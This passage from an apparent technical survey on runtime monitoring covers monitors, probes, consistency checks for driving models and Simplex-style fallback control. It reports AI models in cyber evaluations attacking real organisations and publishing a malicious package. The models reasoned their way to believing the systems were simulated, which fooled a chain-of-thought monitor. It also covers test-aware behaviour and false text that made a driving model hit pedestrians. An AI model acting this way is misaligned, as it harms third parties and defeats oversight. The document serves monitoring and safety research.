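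Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row. If the monitor waits for three, independent false alarms almost disappear, but bursts of false high scores can still trigger it. Waiting also uses up two of the 11 control cycles the car has to start braking.

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is also low when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a robot's runs fail, and the monitor has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Over 10,000 runs, it raises an alarm on 80 of the 100 that fail and 495 of the 9,900 that succeed, so 80 of its 575 alarms, or 14%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.8%.

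Podolinsky and colleagues calculate from their limits that at least 58% to 71% of alarms are correct, but more than half of their calibration runs were failures. If only 1% of runs fail, their formula guarantees that just under 2% of alarms are correct, given a 20% limit on false alarms and a guarantee of catching 35% of failures. An auditor should ask how common failures were in the test data and recalculate the guaranteed share of correct alarms for the failure rate in service.

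Adding a second monitor catches more failures but can add false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses one detector for erratic actions and another for a robot that keeps acting without making progress. The paper notes that raising an alarm whenever either detector does may, in the worst case, increase false alarms. If each detector has a false-positive rate of 5%, their combined rate can reach 10%.

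### Predicting failure and reading the situation

A high failure score means that a run resembles earlier failures, but it does not necessarily show what the agent got wrong about its situation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag et al., 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. The policy may have misjudged where the bowl is, or it may have represented the position correctly and closed too early. These faults look the same from outside but need different repairs.

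VLA-TuG goes beyond a score by predicting one of ten types of failure, such as a failed grasp or the wrong object. On unseen LIBERO-X tasks, its top prediction was right 20% to 26% of the time (averaged over the types), against 14% for always naming the most common type. But even a correct type describes how the task fails, not why it fails. A grasp can fail because the policy misjudged the object's position or because the object was slippery.

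Ahmed and colleagues build their monitor, MIND, from the features of a sparse autoencoder. A feature gets a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next", only if the named fact is true nearly every time the feature is active. The name must then also hold on episodes that weren't used to choose it. During a run, MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active recently and how often it has switched on and off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these records, so each feature's contribution to an alarm can be calculated exactly. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early.

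Using named features did not reduce accuracy. On π0.5, they had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activations, and raised half as many false alarms. The researchers also fixed single features at a high value to see whether the robot moved as the name predicted. In OpenVLA, it did so in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 movements, compared with at most 25% before the intervention. However, they tested only features for decisions, such as closing the gripper, and not features for states, such as being near the bowl. The diagnosis of the gripper uses a feature of each kind, so it depends partly on a name that nobody has tested by intervention.

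To check the situation model itself, an auditor can apply the probes validated before deployment and test whether their readings are consistent. At 15 m/s, the distance to a stationary obstacle should shrink by 1.5 metres per cycle. If a probe gives 38.5 metres, then 37.0, then 39.0, the last reading is 3.5 metres too high. An alarm based on this check can show which property is wrong and by how much, which a failure score can't.

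Even a better probe cannot reveal some of the network's own errors. If the network overestimates every distance by 3 metres, the readings still shrink by 1.5 metres per cycle and look consistent. If it doesn't register a trailer lying on its side, its activations may be the same as on an empty road. Only a second source of data, such as radar, can reveal these errors during operation, and the auditor should use one for every property where a steady error would be dangerous.

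### Written rules over named patterns

Instead of learning a failure score, people can write down which combinations of patterns should raise an alarm. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, do this for language models. They defined 23 patterns in the activations, such as "threaten", "taxation" and "create content", and combined them with AND, OR and NOT. Their rule for scams by a false tax authority is short:

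threaten AND taxation.

To find a pattern in the activations, researchers collect a few hundred short texts that express it and have the model revise each one while thinking about the idea. They record the activations and train a small recurrent network to recognise all 23 patterns. The network then labels the activations as the model writes, and a program checks the rules. This adds 0.21 milliseconds to the roughly 32 that the model needs for each token.

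GAVEL combines readable rules with opaque features, like the designs in which a network finds the objects and rules choose the action. Anyone can read a rule and object to it. For example, the rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which a neutral article about voting would also satisfy. The owner can change a rule without retraining anything. But nobody can read the network that decides whether "threaten" is present, so an auditor has to test each pattern separately, with the same controls as for any other probe.

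Rozenfeld and colleagues report that GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 across nine kinds of misuse and almost no false alarms, even on harmless conversations about related subjects. A classifier trained directly on the kinds of misuse had a false-positive rate of 7%. However, a language model wrote both the training texts and these test conversations. On two sets of ordinary conversations, GAVEL's false-positive rates were 0.8% and 8.8%.

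Part of the reason may be that a pattern normally counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, so the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely two unrelated remarks are to satisfy a rule. A driving monitor would need a window of a few cycles. A rule for the car might be:

object in path AND gap closing AND NOT braking, for three cycles in a row.

An engineer can check this rule in a minute, but its error rates depend on the detectors for all three patterns. If each detector is right 95% of the time when the car is in danger, and their errors are independent, all three are right in only 86% of dangerous cycles. If the rule requires three such cycles in a row, and errors are also independent between cycles, the figure falls to about 63%. The auditor should therefore set error limits for the whole rule, not just for each pattern.

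## Checking the agent's stated view of its situation against its actions

Some agents write down how they see their situation. A driving model may write "stop because a vehicle is blocking the lane" before it plans its path, and a language-model agent may write that it is working in a test environment. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. An auditor can read it without a probe, and a monitor can compare it with what the agent does next. But a model can describe the scene incorrectly, or describe it correctly and then act in a way that doesn't match the description.

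### Two checks

The auditor has to check whether the statement is true of the scene and whether the plan carries it out. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle in its lane. There are four combinations:

| What the car writes | What it plans | True of the scene? | Plan matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the obstacle in our lane" | Full braking | Yes | Yes |
| "Stop for the obstacle in our lane" | Constant speed | Yes | No |
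| "Keep speed since the lane is clear" | Constant speed | No | Yes |
| "Keep speed since the lane is clear" | Full braking | No | No |

In the third row, the car drives into the obstacle, but a monitor that only compares its stated view with its plan raises no alarm because the two agree. In the fourth row, the two disagree, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the car stops in time.

A program can compare the words with the plan while the car is driving, because this requires little more than the model's own output. Checking the words against the scene requires a second source of data, such as radar, or a person who watches the video afterwards.

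### 150 statements from one driving model

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, applied both checks to Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and recorded each of the model's statements with the path it planned for the next 6.4 seconds. They chose 150 of these pairs to cover many kinds of scene and manoeuvre, so the error rates don't describe ordinary driving.

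A statement counted as reliable if the images supported every fact it gave as a reason, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reason justified the manoeuvre. The annotators judged this without looking at the planned path. They found 50 of the 150 statements (33.3%) unreliable. Of these, 43 made false or unsupported claims about the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were illogical; some had two of these faults. In one case the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

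Statements about routine driving were the most reliable. The annotators accepted 61 of 75 statements about keeping to the lane and 40 of 52 about following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. A lane change depends on things the model has to infer, such as whether there will be a gap.

Training a model to drive may make its statements about a scene less accurate. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about cause and effect in traffic scenes.

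Yu and colleagues then compared the 100 reliable statements with the planned paths. In 26 cases, the path did not carry out the statement. For example, a car fails this check if it only slows down when the statement calls for a complete stop. Of the 150 pairs, 74, or just under half, passed both checks.

The annotators also judged whether each path was safe. Of the 100 paths with reliable statements, 9 were unsafe, and 7 of those were inconsistent with the statement. If inconsistency were unrelated to safety, a result this strong would occur about once in 1,000 times. However, one annotator gave both labels for most pairs, so one judgement may have influenced the other. The researchers also collected 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, all with reliable statements, and 10 of these were inconsistent.

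Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but a perfect consistency monitor would still have missed 2 of the 9 unsafe paths and 5 of the 15. It would also have flagged mostly safe paths, since 19 of the 26 inconsistent paths were safe. The 50 unreliable statements came with another 8 unsafe paths, and the researchers did not test their monitors on those.

### Comparing a sentence with a path

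Yu and colleagues built three monitors to check whether a planned path amounts to an action like "nudge left". A program can't check this directly because the path is a list of positions and speeds.

The rule-based monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to translate the statement into standard actions. It translates the path into the same set of standard actions using thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every stated action appears in the path in the same order.

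The ego-frame monitor gives the statement and the path to a judge, usually a large language model, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The judge receives the path as one position every 0.8 seconds, measured relative to the car's initial heading.

The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which it calculates from a detailed map. In one case, the model wrote that the car should nudge left because of a trash bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the ego-frame monitor raised an alarm. But the road curved to the right. Within the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched the model's statement.

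The table shows how the monitors did on the 100 pairs with reliable statements. Jev 1.14 is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

| Monitor | Judge | Inconsistent pairs caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Median time | 95% of checks within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | – | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 2.1 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Ego-frame | Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | Not measured | – |
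| Ego-frame | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 0.09 s | 0.16 s |
| Lane-aware | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | Not measured | – |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s | 12.3 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s | 45.6 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s | 0.16 s |

The rule-based monitor is fast but nearly useless. Its F1 score is slightly lower than the 0.41 a monitor would get by raising an alarm on all 100 pairs.

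The lane data reduced false alarms with every judge. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that ran on a single graphics card, did better with the lane data than the much more capable Opus 5.5 did without it. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions to the lane data, so the improvement comes from both changes. An auditor should therefore ask what data a judge receives before asking which model it is.

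Some of the remaining errors come from missing data. Whether a car is keeping its distance depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead, but the judges received only the car's own motion. Two sometimes took mild acceleration as a sign that the gap was closing. Judges can also take words too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second.

### Which monitor is fast enough?

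In the braking example, the car has 1.1 seconds, or 11 control cycles, to send the brake command. A check takes the rule-based monitor about a fiftieth of a cycle and Jev about one cycle, though sometimes more than one and a half. A typical check with DeepSeek takes more than three times the available time. At 15 m/s, the car travels 56 metres during that check, and the obstacle is 40 metres away.

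Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate monitor, because they ran it through a service that processes queries in batches. Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 391 tokens per check, compared with 691 for DeepSeek. At DeepSeek's speed, it would need about 2 seconds per check, which is still too long.

Even Jev's time is optimistic for a car. It excludes preparing the lane data, and the researchers reached Jev over a network, which a car can't depend on for braking. Jev also raised false alarms on 22 of 74 consistent pairs (30%). At ten plans a second, that would mean about three false alarms every second, and the 5% rate with Opus 5.5 would mean about one every two seconds. Rates in ordinary driving may well be lower, since the researchers deliberately included unusual manoeuvres.

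For now, none of these monitors is both accurate and fast enough to protect the car in the braking example. The slower ones could be useful for plans that take several seconds, such as a lane change, or for selecting drives for an engineer to review.

### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

The auditor can adjust a judge-based monitor by changing which scores raise an alarm. These are the results for the lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5, worked out from the published precision and recall:

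| Scores that raise an alarm | Inconsistent pairs caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| 1 or 2 | 21 | 4 | 84% |
| 1 to 3 | 25 | 17 | 60% |
| 1 to 4 | 26 | about 50 | 34% |

Yu and colleagues suggest the strictest setting for disruptive responses, such as handing control to a fallback, and the loosest for minor ones, such as saving the plan for later review. The scores come from the same 100 pairs the researchers used to compare the monitors, so an auditor should use other data to choose the setting.

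The monitor can also wait until it has flagged two consecutive plans before raising an alarm. In a test with Qwen3.5-4B on 92 pairs, 25 of them inconsistent, a single flag caught 22 inconsistent pairs and raised 16 false alarms. Requiring two consecutive flags caught 15 and raised 2 false alarms, so precision rose from 58% to 88% while recall fell from 88% to 60%. Requiring three caught 11 and still raised 2 false alarms.

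Waiting for a second flag takes at least one more control cycle. With a judge as fast as Jev, the second verdict would arrive about 0.2 seconds after the first of the two plans, leaving most of the 1.1 seconds. But nobody has tested the rule with Jev, whose errors may persist for longer than one plan.

### Does the text steer the car?

A statement can match the plan without influencing it, for example if the model computes both from the same images. To test for influence, researchers replace the statement, keep everything else the same and check whether the planned path changes, much as they do with activations.

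Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran this check on Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION in the driving simulator CARLA. ORION is a driving model that answers three rounds of questions about the scene before it plans a path. The paper that introduced it, *ORION* (2025), gave examples in which the path followed the reasoning, and called this "surprising interpretability".

ORION's words agreed well with its driving. In every type of scene and at every distance, the stated change of speed matched the planned one at least 74% of the time. Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse in some situations. When it was approaching a stopped car at medium range, its stated and planned changes of speed matched only 13% of the time, partly because its text still gave braking as the action after it had slowed to a very low speed.

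Replacing the text, by contrast, did change the model's plans. Nguyen and colleagues inserted a statement about a pedestrian into Alpamayo 1.5 when the road was empty, and the distance it planned to cover in the next 2 seconds fell by 0.35 metres on average. A statement about a car reduced the distance by 0.39 metres, and one about accelerating increased it by 0.08 metres. When the model received the statement about a car at every step, it had travelled 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. As a control, the researchers removed the model's own text and reinserted it in the same way, which did not change its plans.

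ORION also responded to the text, but not to its meaning. When the researchers took a statement that had made ORION brake and inserted it at other moments, the distance ORION planned to travel in the next 3 seconds fell by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order reduced it by 0.43 metres, and a single repeated word reduced it by 0.85 metres.

A model whose text steers it can also act on false text. The researchers placed obstacles on the road and gave Alpamayo 1.5 a false statement that the road was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. Without the false statement, it always stopped. The statement had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, apparently because the car was conspicuous enough.

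CARLA's images look different from the real recordings Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues think this made the model rely more on its text, so they treat these effect sizes as upper bounds.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used real recordings instead. They changed the meaning of each statement, measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. They also blanked the model's cameras for comparison. Changing the meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. ORION again reacted more to losing its text than to a change in the text's meaning.

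Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak. It is weak compared with the effect of the cameras, but the largest of these changes moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres. In the braking example, the car stops just 25 centimetres short of the obstacle.

They also compared stated directions with planned ones, without changing anything. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. This figure may exaggerate the problem because the researchers judged direction by the path's final sideways position, apparently without allowing for bends in the road. By that measure, the correct nudge around the trash bin would count as a contradiction.

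The path planned by AutoVLA, another driving model, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. But changing the meaning of its text moved the path by at most 0.2 metres on average in the same set of recordings, while deleting the text moved it by 0.45 metres. As with ORION, the path usually agreed with the text, but this did not mean that the text determined the path.

In a further test, the researchers edited the camera images to erase an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck. The new statements never mentioned the erased object, so they do respond to what the cameras show. The researchers could only erase objects that were in the images, so the test doesn't cover objects that a model makes up. In some cases the statement changed but the path did not change to match it.

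### Consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrives at its action. Reasoning can have one property without the other. An annotator compared the statements of two Alpamayo versions, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, in 200 scenes. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its statement was only as good as the earlier version's, or worse.

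They describe faithful reasoning as a chain:

images → description of the scene → justification → named manoeuvre → path.

If each step in a driving model depends only on the one before it, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car turn right, whatever the cameras show. Each step will also be consistent with the previous one. But consistency doesn't prove this dependence, because a model could compute its path directly from the images and still write a matching explanation. A consistency check can therefore show that an explanation is wrong, but not that it is the real reason for the car's path.

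Foutter and colleagues also trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check the steps automatically. Among other tasks, it judges whether the description fits the images, a check that Yu and colleagues did by hand. It was right 81% of the time, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases. This is promising, but a monitor that wrongly rejected even a tenth of sound statements would raise a false alarm every second.

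When they used the critic's verdicts as a reward in training, 61% of the resulting model's statements were consistent at every step, compared with 43% for a model they rewarded only for accurate paths. The AI model Gemini provided both the labels for training the critic and these final scores, so the driving model may have learned to produce statements that Gemini in particular scores as consistent. The researchers also inserted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. They report that their model responded correctly in both words and path in 7.6% of these scenes, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5 (4.6%). That is about five scenes compared with three, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

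A mismatch between a model's statement and its plan means different things depending on whether the text influences the plan. If it does, as it partly does in Alpamayo 1.5, a false statement tends to produce a matching plan, so the auditor should concentrate on whether statements are true. If it doesn't, as in ORION, the statement and the plan are closer to two separate interpretations of the same images. A mismatch then shows that at least one is wrong, but the statement can't explain why the car acted as it did.

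### When the situation may be a test

Language-model agents work with files, programs and networks instead of streets. Their situation model has to include whether these systems are real or part of a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a language model's recognition that it is being tested.

Recognising a test is not a mistake, but it can make the results misleading. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 1% of the cases it considers tests and 10% of the cases it considers real. If it recognises 90% of tests, the auditor will measure a rate of

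0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

In service, if it correctly considers 95% of cases real, the rate will be about 9.6%, five times as high.

The opposite error, mistaking a real system for a test, can do direct harm. An auditor should therefore add to the list of required properties whether the system is real and whether the agent has permission to act on it. The ground truth comes from network records and the terms of the task. The agent must be right about both properties before its first action that could affect the system.

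A probe for the first entry needs more care than a probe for distance. The auditor can easily label transcripts as tests or real work, but needs to know which the model takes its situation to be. Test transcripts may also share a style, so the probe might detect the wording of the instructions instead. The auditor should hold out whole test environments, as with whole streets, and check whether changing the evidence that the situation is a test changes both the probe's reading and the agent's actions.

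### Three agents that reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes what happened when this part of the situation model was wrong. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found that in six of them, the models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

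Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet. The instructions didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Each time, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company's systems were real, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

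Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Early in the run, the model wrote that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, although the year really was 2026.

An internal research model also assumed that the systems it reached were part of the exercise. Later it noticed that one of them had no connection to the task, concluded that this system was real, and stopped.

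In July, Anthropic accepted much of what the models had written. It said the models had believed the systems were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios also reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation".

### Testing whether the stated belief explained the actions

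In September, Anthropic withdrew that account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

For the new assessment, the investigators mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning. They also used resampling, in which they restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was not a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If its belief in a simulation had caused its actions, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

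The investigators also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to take these results as signs of a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly but didn't while pursuing the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. In several places, Mythos 5 had responded to such signs by writing that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

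Follow-up questions were less useful. Mythos 5 answered inconsistently, and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or contradicted it. This evidence is too weak to settle what the model took its situation to be, but it agrees with the resampling results.

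The other two models had different faults. Opus 4.7 correctly took the company to be real but mistakenly thought it had permission to attack. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its belief about permission did affect its actions. The internal research model had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped on its own. But it usually continued the attack when the investigators restarted it from earlier points, which shows that a single run can give the wrong impression of how an agent behaves.

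Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so it is hard to tell how they would act on real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The model had been given internet access on purpose, so a configuration error can't explain what happened.

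### A monitor needs its own evidence

Time is less of a problem for these agents than for a car, because the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours and a monitor could spend several seconds on each important action. The greater danger is that the monitor accepts the agent's account. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run to look for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions during a run caught this behaviour reliably.

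A judge of driving plans does better when it also receives the lane's position, and a monitor for a language-model agent similarly needs facts that the agent didn't supply. For example, a connection to a public network address is evidence of a real system, whatever the agent writes. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, including public addresses. The search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second review of those by Claude found the same four serious incidents and no others. Checks like this are hard for an agent to evade through what it writes, but they flag so many harmless cases that something still has to judge which cases matter.

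## Responding to an alarm before the deadline

When a monitor raises an alarm, a simpler controller has to take over from the learned agent early enough to prevent the accident. A slow monitor therefore has to raise its alarm earlier than a fast one. Engineers had a standard design for this long before neural networks drove cars, and its switching rule does not require knowing what the agent represents.

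### A learned controller, a simple one and a switch

This design is called the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, here the neural network, normally drives the car. A high-assurance controller, the fallback, guarantees safety but may drive less well. A decision module monitors the car's state and the network's proposed actions, and switches between the controllers.

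The module can't wait until the car is about to hit something. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which no controller can save. A state is recoverable only if the fallback can keep the car safe from then on. For a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s², the obstacle must be at least 23.25 metres away.

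Because the module checks only once per control cycle, it has to look one cycle ahead:

1. Work out every state the car could be in at the next check if the network stays in control.
2. If the fallback could still reach safety from all of them, leave the network in control.
3. Otherwise, hand over now.

Suppose the car is in a recoverable state at one check. If the module leaves the network in control, the car will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. If the module hands control to the fallback, the fallback starts from a recoverable state. The car therefore stays safe whatever the network commands, as long as it started in a recoverable state.

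The earlier braking rule, which brakes at 24.75 metres, allows for one more cycle at constant speed. But "every state" includes those in which the network accelerates. If it could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the brakes take hold, 0.4 seconds later, the car would reach 16.2 m/s and need

15 × 0.4 + ½ × 3 × 0.4² + 16.2² / (2 × 6) = 28.1 metres.

A designer can assume the worst command and set the handover at 28.1 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique for this, which shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a timestep. Alternatively, the module can examine the command the network has proposed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check that calculates what happens if the complex controller acts for one more interval and the fallback then takes over. If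 the proposed command is to hold the speed, handing over at 24.75 metres is enough.

The module also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the danger condition clears. Near the limit, an unlatched car could switch between the network and full braking several times a second. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car having stopped.

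### How monitor delay moves the switching point

If the module waits for a monitor's verdict, the car keeps moving. At 15 m/s, each extra 100 milliseconds of waiting moves the latest switching point 1.5 metres further from the obstacle. The distances below are how far the car must be from the obstacle when the monitor receives the decisive camera frame, assuming constant speed.

| Monitor delay | Latest switching point |
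|---|---|
| None | 24.75 m |
| 100 ms | 26.25 m |
| 550 ms | 33 m |
| 1 s | 39.75 m |
| 3.75 s | 81 m |

The obstacle comes into view at 40 metres, so a monitor that takes one second leaves only 25 centimetres to spare. At 30 m/s, each 100 milliseconds of delay uses up 3 metres.

A slow monitor also makes the fallback interrupt good driving. If the network brakes gently at 3 m/s² and would stop 2 metres short of the obstacle, a fallback with no monitor delay never intervenes. If the monitor takes 550 milliseconds, the fallback has to allow for the car holding its speed for that much longer. It therefore takes control 14 metres from the obstacle, even though the car has already slowed to 8.6 m/s and nothing is wrong.

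Designers can build a delay into the recoverable set if they know its upper limit. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) mentions Net-Simplex, a version that does this for network connections. Designers can also prepare for a late answer. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use run-time checks instead of verifying the fallback in advance, so even the fallback can be a neural network. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such designs check whole sequences of commands and use a stored safe sequence if a check runs out of time. For the car, the stored sequence could be a braking sequence that passed its check in the previous cycle.

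### An envelope written by hand

People can write the switching rule as a formula that applies to any planner. The best-known example for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rule for following another vehicle requires a gap of at least

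vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2c),

where v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car needs a response time ρ, during which it might accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle ahead brakes at c at most. If the gap is too small, the car must brake, whatever the planner proposes.

With the values used above and a stationary vehicle ahead (u = 0), the formula gives 28.1 metres, the same as the Simplex rule. If the vehicle ahead is also travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the car needs 14 metres. RSS also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility.

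An auditor can check this envelope without opening the network, and the developer can retrain the planner without changing it. However, the guarantee depends partly on assumptions about other road users. If the vehicle ahead hits a wall and stops instantly, a car following 14 metres behind could hit it at 13 m/s (47 km/h). RSS allows this because it is designed to keep the car from causing accidents and can't prevent every accident. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a Simplex design for vehicles that assumes the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. If that vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² for one second, it will be 4 metres closer than predicted. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists assumptions about other road users that developers of such models have to consider, but lets them choose the values.

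The other assumption, as with any braking rule, is that perception is correct. RSS does not use the planner's situation model, but it still needs a distance and a speed, which should come from a separate source such as radar. If a probe of the planner's activations then gives a distance 3 metres longer than the radar's, the car can keep a larger gap before it reaches the limit.

### Evidence from flight tests

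Run-time assurance systems check and correct a controller during operation. Their strongest record comes from aircraft with human pilots, whose actions nobody can verify in advance either. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

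Auto GCAS predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and starts it when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. To set the timing, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The resulting criterion was 1.5 seconds. If the system starts its manoeuvre with less time than that to spare, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention isn't a nuisance. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

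Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that blends commands instead of switching:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the safety margin that would remain if the fallback took over now, and β sets how sharply control shifts. For a car with β = 0.5 per metre, the fallback would supply 8% of the command at a margin of 5 metres, 37% at 2 metres and all of it at zero.

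The researchers flew this system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. They report success on all 14, although the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a delay. Fourteen successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

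There is less evidence for learned controllers. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to demonstrate neural networks under run-time assurance. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a network flies in formation with another aircraft. The plan includes a safety pilot who can take over at any time, and separate tests of the collision avoidance with a scripted controller replacing the network. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer reports that a system for taxiing aircraft stayed safe despite defects in its neural network.

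Cofer's system follows ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". A 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) counts a learned component as a complex function because nobody can trace its code back to requirements. The component may still behave unexpectedly, and the surrounding architecture has to keep that behaviour from affecting safety, so following the standard is not evidence that the network's situation model is correct.

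### Cheap checks first

Fast monitors tend to raise too many false alarms, and accurate ones tend to be slow. A designer can combine them in stages:

1. **Every cycle:** the distance rule and a linear probe, which together take well under a millisecond.
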